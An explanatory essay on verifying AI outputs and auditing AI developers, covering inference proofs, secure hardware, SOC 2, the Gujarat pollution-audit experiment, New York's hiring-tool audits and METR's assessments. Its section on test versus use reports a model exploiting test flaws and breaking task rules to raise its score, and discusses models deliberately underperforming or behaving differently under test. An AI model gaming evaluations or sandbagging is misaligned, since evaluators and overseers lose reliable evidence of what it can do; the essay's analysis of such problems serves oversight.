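Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for a tenth of its replies. If each proof covered a full reply, 30 random requests for proof would have a 96% chance of exposing the provider. FlashProve's default proof covers only one token, and the cheaper model often picks the same token as the promised one. If the two models agree 80% of the time, each request has only a 2% chance of exposing the swap, so a 95% chance takes about 150 requests. Generating those proofs one at a time takes less than two and a half hours on one GPU. The provider must commit to its replies before learning which ones it has to prove. Otherwise, it could use the cheaper model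 only for replies it won't have to prove.

When the weights are public, a customer can verify an output with less computation. In the method by Merbaum and colleagues, the provider computes the matrix products, and the customer's computer checks them with a variant of Freivalds' test and does the remaining steps. The most computationally demanding part of the check depends only on the public weights, so anyone can prepare it in advance. A laptop not powerful enough to run Llama 4 received and verified 7 to 15 of the model's tokens a second, with almost no extra work for the provider. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another approach, in which the provider commits to all the intermediate results but reveals only a sample. Checking the sample takes 12 milliseconds but can miss a small change outside it.

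### Signed statements from secure hardware

Some processors and AI chips can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an area that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When the program starts, the hardware measures the loaded software and signs the result, a process called attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the signature can be traced to the manufacturer, so a remote customer can verify what is running. If the program then signs its replies, the customer can tell which software produced them.

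This takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof because the chip runs the model in the ordinary way. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) attributes most of the overhead on NVIDIA's H100 to encrypting data as it moves between the processor and the GPU, plus a delay each time the GPU starts a task. The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs, though NVIDIA's next generation protects both.

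The customer has to trust the chip maker and trust that nobody has extracted a signing key. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack using less than $1,000 of equipment. They put a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. Identical data was encrypted the same way each time, so they could infer some of the data and recover the keys that sign attestations. With a stolen key, they ran work outside the protected area of a GPU while passing NVIDIA's attestation.

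AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) offers no fix, because AMD considers physical attacks out of scope. Intel (2025) takes the same position. That position is reasonable if the threat is a remote hacker, but much less reassuring when the customer wants protection from the provider, who can open the server and may own the building. An independent data centre would help, because the provider would then need an accomplice to reach the machine.

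The two approaches can be combined. In *Slalom* (2018), secure hardware sends the matrix products to a faster, untrusted processor and checks the results with Freivalds' test. For a weight matrix W, the hardware picks a secret column s and computes Ws once. When the other processor returns y as the product xW for an input row x, the hardware only has to compare x(Ws) with ys. But an attacker who learned s could make wrong answers pass.

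### Proof of execution and proof of correctness

A proof of execution shows that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input, but not that the output is correct. If a model answers that 2 + 2 = 5, the provider can rigorously prove that the model produced that answer. Lean's proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of lean-zip's round trip, by contrast, are about the theorem and the program themselves. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) states that a proof certifies only the relation that somebody encoded.

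Knowing which model ran can still fix a weakness in other evidence. If Doctronic updates its AI, for example, the record it built up with doctors belongs to the older version. A proof of execution could show that the version doctors reviewed also handled today's prescription renewals. Outside evaluators could also use such a proof to confirm that customers get the model the evaluators tested. The proof would not show that a renewal was safe, because it would be equally valid if the patient had forgotten to mention a pregnancy.

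### Showing a checker's verdict to a distant party

Suppose a software supplier won't show its code to a customer, but both trust a particular AI model to review it. The supplier could prove that the model answered "approve" when given the agreed instructions and code with a certain fingerprint. A zero-knowledge proof can hide both the code and the model's weights. The customer would also need evidence that the program they received was built from that code.

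The verdict can still be wrong, because AI reviewers miss many errors. The supplier could also run the review many times, with small edits to the code, and prove only the run that ended in approval. Letting the customer supply the random number, as Sable does, stops the supplier from rerunning the same review until it gets an approval, but not from editing the code between runs. To guard against that, the customer needs a record of every attempt.

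Length is another obstacle. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). Sable has proved 16,384 tokens, perhaps 1,500 lines of code, in 398 seconds. If the code is public and the check takes little compute, it is easier for the customer to rerun it, as outsiders did with the Riemann proof.

A signature is more practical than a proof when a computer has to act on the verdict at once. For example, Anthropic has suggested in its work on secure hardware that its servers might one day require a signature from a safety classifier before running a model on a request. A proof that takes a minute to create and 20 seconds to check would delay every reply.

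## Compliance certificates and the auditor's incentives

A cryptographic proof is evidence about a single output, but companies that buy software mostly rely on evidence about the supplier. In the United States, this is usually a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's controls, the routines that protect customers' data. The supplier chooses and pays the accounting firm, and customers accept the report instead of inspecting the supplier themselves.

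This saves a lot of work, because a supplier with 500 customers would otherwise have to host 500 inspections of the same systems. Many suppliers also can't sell without a report. *While tech week talks AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Scytale, which sells compliance software, sent an LED truck through New York's Tech Week to warn start-ups that their next customer would ask for SOC 2. The warning gave start-ups a commercial reason to get an audit, separate from wanting to know whether their security works.

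### What the accountants examine

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria for SOC 2 reports. Every report covers security, and a supplier can add other subjects, such as privacy or whether its systems process data accurately. The criteria are general; one requires, roughly, that a company test and approve changes to its software before using them. The company decides which controls it will use to meet each criterion, and the auditor judges whether they are suitable. A Type 1 report gives only that judgment, as of a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, which 7ASecurity's *SOC 2 Compliance* (2026) gives as six to twelve months.

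Honeycomb's rule that a person must review every code change is a control of this kind. An auditor would typically test it by taking a sample of changes and checking that each has a recorded approval. If the auditor samples 25 changes out of 4,000 and all 25 have approvals, up to about 11% of all the changes could still lack one, by the same calculation as for Utah's prescriptions. The approvals also don't show whether anyone read the changes, because a reviewer who approved 60 in an afternoon without reading them would leave the same record as one who read them all.

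A SOC 2 report can support the claim that a company follows its own procedures, but it is weak evidence about the results of those procedures. A report on an AI company might show that former employees lose access to customer data, but it would not normally help a customer decide whether the company's model gives correct answers. The report also leaves out systems the company placed outside the scope of the audit and anything that changed after the audit period ended.

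Strictly speaking, the report isn't a certificate. The accountants can qualify their opinion, and a Type 2 report lists the tests they ran and any that failed. A customer who sees only a badge on a website misses this. Sulat's *The $300 million compliance factory that certified nothing* argues that buyers seldom request the full report, which may run to 80 pages, and that few of those who request it read it or could tell a real control from a fictional one. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement. If it is roughly right, a supplier has little reason to pay for a thorough audit, and a strict auditor will lose work to a lenient one.

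### The accusations against Delve

Delve, a start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator, sold software that was supposed to get companies through SOC 2 and similar audits quickly. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused the company of fabricating evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then approved (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). The writer also alleged that Delve skipped major requirements while telling customers they were fully compliant, and that its "US-based auditors" were really Indian firms.

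The accusation drew on a leaked spreadsheet with hundreds of customers' draft reports. According to ComplianceHub's retelling of the writer's analysis, 493 or 494 of them were essentially identical SOC 2 reports.

Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the company attributed the similarities to standard industry templates.

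That explanation could account for some of the similarity. Companies that rent the same cloud services and buy the same compliance software will have many of the same controls, and people rarely write the description of a password policy from scratch. It would not account for identical test results, because auditors who test hundreds of companies should find different problems at some of them. Writing a conclusion before the testing would be a more serious problem. Comparing the reports with dated evidence from each customer's systems could settle whether the test results are real and whether the conclusions came first, but an outsider who has only a spreadsheet of drafts can't make that comparison.

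Inc. named Lovable, an AI company, among the customers moving to Delve's rivals, but Infinity Compliance reports that Lovable says it isn't a Delve customer. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026) reports that around 3 April, Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory and asked the founders to leave. By then Delve had also been accused of passing off another company's open-source software as its own work, so Y Combinator's decision doesn't confirm the claims about audits. It also isn't a finding by a court or a regulator.

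IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that legal liability for any flaws in the certificates may fall on the companies that relied on them. Those companies may have had no part in the flaws, but they had shown the certificates to their own customers.

Whatever the truth about Delve, it is a problem, even when everyone is honest, for the same software to gather the evidence, draft the report and recommend the auditor. The auditor then depends on both the software company and the supplier for future work, and both want the audit to go smoothly.

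### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

It is usually hard to tell how much a client's money affects an auditor, because nobody repeats the audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, in which four economists worked with the state's pollution regulator and arranged for audits to be repeated.

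Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plant hired a certified auditor, who was supposed to visit three times, measure air and water pollution, and send the results to the regulator. On paper, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

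The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The control group of 240 kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
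- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

At the end of the second year, the colleges also took surprise readings at a sample of control plants, whose auditors had no reason to expect them. This gave 1,118 pairs of readings across both groups. The last two rows of the table are approximate figures calculated from the first three.

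| Pollution readings | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Assigned auditor, paid from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Within the limit, according to the repeat reading | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| False reports as a share of readings really over the limit | 65% | 14% |
| False reports as a share of readings the auditor passed | 34% | 8% |

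Under the ordinary system, auditors passed about two thirds of the readings that should have failed, so about a third of the passes on file with the regulator were wrong. The new system cut false reports by roughly 80%.

Pollution varies from day to day, so even an honest auditor's reading won't match one taken ten days later. But daily variation should produce differences in both directions, and these mostly went one way. For particles in boiler smoke, 73% of the control auditors' readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. Auditors seem to have favoured numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

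In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked for plants in both groups, which let Duflo and colleagues compare each firm's reports across the two groups. These firms reported more pollution at the plants where they were assigned than at the plants that had hired them, so the new system didn't work by attracting better auditors.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

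This result is less solid than the one about false reports. It depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because those plants had long records of violations and their other readings were high too. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

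The regulator's penalties probably explain why. Plants slightly over the limit seldom faced closure or lost their electricity, and could expect a letter instead. Plants at more than ten times the limit were ordered to close, had their electricity cut off or were warned of closure over 70% of the time. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from an honest audit, and they were the ones that cleaned up. More truthful audits changed behaviour where the regulator acted on them, but apparently not elsewhere.

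Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive, because the estimates rest on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does and include only part of what plants spent on reducing it.

### Four changes in one package

Every plant in the treatment group got the whole package, so the experiment can't show which part mattered. The sample was too small to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of them would work alone:

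- With higher pay and no repeat readings, auditors could pocket the extra money or return it to the plant.
- With repeat readings and no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get hired.
- With random assignment and the old fees, an honest auditor would lose money on every visit.

There is some weaker evidence about individual parts. Reported pollution at the treatment plants had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy bonus began. Nothing similar happened at the control plants, so the bonus probably had its own effect. But the researchers didn't assign the bonus at random, and something else may have changed that season.

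The repeat readings probably mattered too. If an auditor falsified ten visits and each had an independent 20% chance of a repeat reading, the chance of no repeats would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Near the end of the experiment, audit firms that had recently had a repeat reading at one of their plants also reported more accurately at control plants, perhaps because they realised readings could be repeated there too. Duflo and colleagues consider this evidence tentative.

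### Can a good name keep auditors honest?

The usual defence of client-paid auditing is that auditors depend on their reputation. A firm that signs false reports will eventually become known for it, and its signature will then be worthless to future clients. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo et al., 2013), a companion paper, tests for this effect among the auditors that Gujarat's control plants had hired.

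Of the 17 audit firms whose accuracy could be measured, 15 reported less pollution on average than the repeat readings showed, though the gap was statistically significant for only seven. The worst understated pollution by 1.5 standard deviations, while a few were close to accurate. It is surprising that accurate firms survived, since any plant could hire a more obliging one.

The more accurate firms seem to have earned more. Among the control plants, firms at the 75th percentile of accuracy had 12% higher audit fees than firms at the 25th, and higher consulting fees, although with so few firms neither difference was statistically significant. Plants audited by firms at the 75th percentile also had a 22% lower rate of costly penalties, a statistically significant difference.

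Duflo and colleagues think that cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to signal to the regulator that they had little to hide. The head of the regulator told the researchers that his agency knew which auditors were good and which were bad. Dirtier plants had no use for such a signal and bought cheap, lenient audits instead.

If this is right, some client-paid auditors can be trusted, since some of these were accurate and apparently benefited from it. But reputation supported only a niche of honest firms and didn't change the rest of the market, where about a third of the passes were false. It also depended on a reader who saw reports from many auditors, inspected plants itself and could punish them. A company that buys a few software products a year has none of those advantages. A bank that reads hundreds of SOC 2 reports might be able to learn which accountants find problems, and could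 refuse reports from the others.

### From factories to software and AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their result may not hold in other industries or countries. Two years is also a short time, and they note that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. They believe the underlying conflict of interest exists in every market where clients pay for their own audits, which would include SOC 2, but their remedy is harder to apply elsewhere.

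A second team can repeat a pollution reading with the same equipment. Another auditor can likewise repeat parts of a SOC 2 audit, such as testing whether a former employee's login still works or checking a new sample of code changes for approvals. But whether a company chose suitable controls is a matter of judgment, and two honest auditors may disagree about it. The same is true of audits of AI systems. A second laboratory can rerun tests on the same version of a model, and a second panel of doctors can review the same prescriptions, but neither has an agreed way to measure whether a company is careful enough.

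Somebody also has to run and fund the pool. In Gujarat, a regulator could tell plants which auditor to use, and the researchers raised the money. SOC 2 is a private arrangement in which thousands of customers each gain a little from a better audit, so none of them has much reason to organise a pool. (Insurers have more at stake, as discussed later.) Random assignment would also be expensive where an auditor needs months to understand a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, which seems sensible for a large software company and even more so for a frontier AI developer.

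Repeat checks on a random sample of audits look like the easiest part to copy, because they don't change who hires the auditor. The Gujarat study doesn't show whether they would be enough on their own. As long as clients choose their auditors, leniency brings in business, so the checks would have to cost a dishonest firm more than it gains from being lenient.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

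New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated employment decision tool (AEDT), such as software that ranks job applicants, unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023, according to its *AEDT FAQ*.

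The audit's main product is an impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with poor results once it has published them. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, objects even to the name "bias audit", because these audits measure only one kind of bias and only by race and gender. They also don't test whether the software picks people who can do the job.

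Employers have considerable discretion to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer who says that a recruiter weighs the score equally with an interview may not be covered. A missing audit therefore doesn't prove a violation, and an outsider can't easily find out whether the employer broke the law or was exempt. Similarly, about 30% of the plants in the Gujarat experiment filed no audit in a given year, and some of them claimed to be exempt.

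In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises it. The department had looked at the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies' audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

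The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% of them never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. The department had relied mostly on complaints to find violations, so the low number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

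Those 17 problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how companies published the results. They are potential violations, and one company may account for several. Every company in the sample had published an audit, so the sample can't show how many employers should have commissioned one and didn't.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had only followed up complaints because its resources were limited. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on these audits, the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all of the Comptroller's 17 cases.

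Enforcement may since have become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The law firm lists algorithmic decisions among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

With that capacity, the city could try its own version of Gujarat's repeat readings. Impact ratios are easy to calculate, so the department could ask a random fifth of employers for the data behind their published figures and recalculate the ratios. That would expose calculation errors and omitted groups, but it would miss any employer that had decided the law didn't cover its software and never hired an auditor.

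## Outside audits of AI developers

A SOC 2 report covers how a supplier protects data, and New York's bias audits cover one kind of hiring software. Neither examines the company that trained the AI model inside a supplier's product. An audit of that company could check whether it tests its models for dangerous abilities, follows its own safety rules and protects its models from theft. Many products use the same few models, so one audit could be relevant to a very large number of outputs.

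In January 2026 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes these audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the institute's plan. The plan applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards.

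### AVERI's four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report finding no serious problems after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose giving each audit an AI Assurance Level (AAL), which shows how much the auditor had to take on trust. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Time | What auditors can see | What they can detect | What they can miss |
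|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' internals; samples of logs; safety documents and incident records; staff in several departments | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
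| AAL-3, high | Years | All models and training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware; surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

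An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. But at both levels the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. Only the top two levels are meant to deal with a dishonest developer. AAL-4 borrows from arms control because the United States and China might one day want to verify each other's commitments.

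Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January they thought AAL-2 would be practical by mid-2026, but considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible for now.

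They also want auditors to judge the company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about its developer. For example, a company could put good safeguards on its public chatbot while its staff use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. Or it could secure the chatbot well but leave the model's weights easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without any safeguards.

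### METR's assessments of Anthropic

The nearest thing to these audits so far is the work METR has done at Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues count METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits. (Three of their co-authors work at METR.)

In spring 2026 METR reviewed part of another Anthropic report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that this answer is compatible with any risk from 0 to 50%.

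Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees believed the model met the threshold, after following up with five who had at first answered differently. But the company's correspondence with METR showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and expected the company to correct this.

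METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. It considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate by itself. The outside review was useful because it disclosed how weak the company's argument was, as well as METR's agreement with the conclusion.

The autumn assessment went deeper, with METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people working on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research, since a large acceleration could create risks even while people still choose the research direction. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had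 between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

The table compares these two assessments with a shorter one, for which METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

| | Spring review | Autumn assessment | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 March to 27 April | 12 August to 29 October | 10 business days of access |
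| What METR could see | Private supplement to the report; redacted passages; answers to over two dozen questions | About 15 interviews; internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use | The model, through an API |
| What it did not settle | Whether automating AI research gives early warning of danger in other sciences | How far the result applies to work without clear right answers | Whether Anthropic complied with its own thresholds; whether the model is well aligned |
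| Who controlled publication | Anthropic could redact the review or veto it, but did neither | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Anthropic could review and edit the text; METR approved the final version |

In the autumn, METR had access to more people and data than AAL-1 requires, and it spent about as long as AAL-2 suggests. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR also studied only one question, whereas AVERI wants auditors to cover the whole company.

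### Payment and control over publication

METR is funded by donations and says that AI companies have also given it access and free tokens. It took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment or the Opus 5.5 evaluation. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest in client-paid auditing, but METR still depends on the companies' goodwill for future access.

The developer also influences what the public learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, and METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers which ones depended on redacted evidence. But outsiders can't examine that evidence,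 so they have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR acknowledges that much of that evidence could be read in several ways.

These terms have improved. An older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that METR should not be described as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, partly because it then had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies. Terms still vary between developers. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text METR published about its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

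Auditors' private access can change what the public learns. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

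### From an audited developer to a reliable output

Suppose a law firm uses an AI model to summarise contracts, and the model's developer has passed an AAL-2 audit. The firm could be wrong, for several reasons, to infer from the audit that it can rely on the summaries.

An audit may cover different risks from the ones that matter to a particular user. AVERI's scheme covers misuse, unintended behaviour that could cause large-scale harm, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Brundage and colleagues compared these categories with 300 recent AI incidents. The incidents that didn't fit included cases without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a machine-learning book. An auditor could therefore follow the scheme faithfully without checking for invented citations, which matter a great deal to a law firm.

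An audit may also describe a model that has since changed. METR published pre-release evaluations of four Claude models between 9 June and 9 November 2026, so a yearly audit would have been out of date within months. Even a pre-release evaluation can lag behind the model. METR's (2026) summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives its observations as of 23 September, almost seven weeks before publication, and its later report calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early". A cryptographic proof of inference could show that the model had changed, but somebody would still have to audit the new one.

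The model can behave differently even if its weights stay the same. The law firm may give it new instructions, connect it to a document archive or let it send emails. The developer may also loosen a filter or route some requests to a cheaper model. Brundage and colleagues call the developer's changes configuration drift, and want audit findings to expire automatically when their underlying assumptions no longer hold. They would review slow-moving areas like governance once or twice a year, check major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the running system continuously. These measures would help with the developer's changes but much less with the customer's own tools, and the plan does not cover companies that merely build on a model.

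Finally, tests sample only some uses. Suppose the auditor's tests resemble 95% of the firm's contracts, and the model makes a serious mistake on 1% of those. The other 5% are of a kind nobody tested, and it makes a serious mistake on 30% of them. The overall error rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%,

which is well over twice the rate in the tests, and about 60% of the mistakes come from the untested kind. These figures are invented, but the firm could get real ones by having its lawyers check a sample of its own summaries. The audit is better suited to questions the firm can't investigate for itself, such as whether the developer protects clients' documents and responds properly to incidents.

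### Behaviour under test and in use

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. In an interview with Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the same "Volkswagen problem" in AI. An AI model may behave differently in tests even if nobody at the company intends it to.

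METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how test results can mislead. The model often exploited flaws in the test software or broke a task's rules to get a better score. METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Its estimate of the model's abilities therefore depended heavily on how it found and scored the cheating. Evaluators overestimate what the model can do honestly if they count cheating as success, and they do this unknowingly when they fail to detect it.

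This doesn't show that the model recognised the test and behaved better because of it. A customer might see the same cheating at work, and the evaluation would then have been a fair warning. METR notes that the instructions and software around a model can affect how often it cheats, so the rate in a customer's product could be higher or lower. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. At AAL-2, auditors would look for that partly by examining the model's internals, since its answers alone may not reveal it.

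Tests can also be too easy, and evaluators then have to rely more on the companies they are evaluating. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model can do. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it reached that view only with other evidence, including a little from Anthropic. By September, METR (2026) was basing its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 primarily on information from the developer, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

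### The law in December 2026

No US federal law requires outside audits of AI developers. However, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by 31 December. The promises are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies have until 31 January to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so the auditors may start work before they have many standards to check those controls against.

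*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
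- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer can release an advanced model, and would leave the testing to independent verification organisations, which are private bodies.
- The revised FRONTIER Act would also use these private bodies but would set no binding federal safety standards.

The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have set uniform national rules to avoid differing state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. A separate discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would require large developers to hire private verifiers licensed by the federal government.

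In July, Illinois's AI safety law was the only one in the country that required third-party audits, DLA Piper (2026) reported. Auditors must be independent and experienced, and developers must give them all the material they need. Audits will not be required until 2028, according to *AI Regulatory Compliance in 2026* (Rieben, 2026).

California has focused on the auditors. On 9 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets out how private verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The bills seem to provide a framework for voluntary audits rather than require companies to have them. The Virginia General Assembly asked a commission to report by November on whether to license verification organisations, and a bill in the Minnesota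 Legislature would license them.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, but not to hire outsiders to do it. Developers who sign the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act agree to use independent evaluators as well, with exceptions, such as when they search for a qualified one and can't find any. The European Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it. Brundage and colleagues judge that the code fully covers misuse and unintended behaviour, while California's and New York's existing laws on frontier AI cover them only in part.

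### Private auditors, government evaluators or no mandate

Brundage and colleagues want mostly private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to recruit enough specialists and keep up with new models, and that it is safer if the state doesn't hold every kind of power over AI. Andrew Freedman is the chief executive of Fathom, a group that supported SB 813. He told ISE Magazine that private verification "keeps pace with the technology instead of freezing a single test into law" (*California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*).

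Those auditors are hard to keep independent because they have so few possible clients. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as a warning about auditors who earn most of their money from a few large companies, and their proposal would require auditors to have varied sources of income at AAL-2. A firm that specialises in frontier developers could hardly meet that requirement, since only six companies signed the White House accord. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from pooled fees, as in Gujarat, would help. The public body that Brundage and colleagues propose to inspect the auditors would also help if it could withdraw their accreditation.

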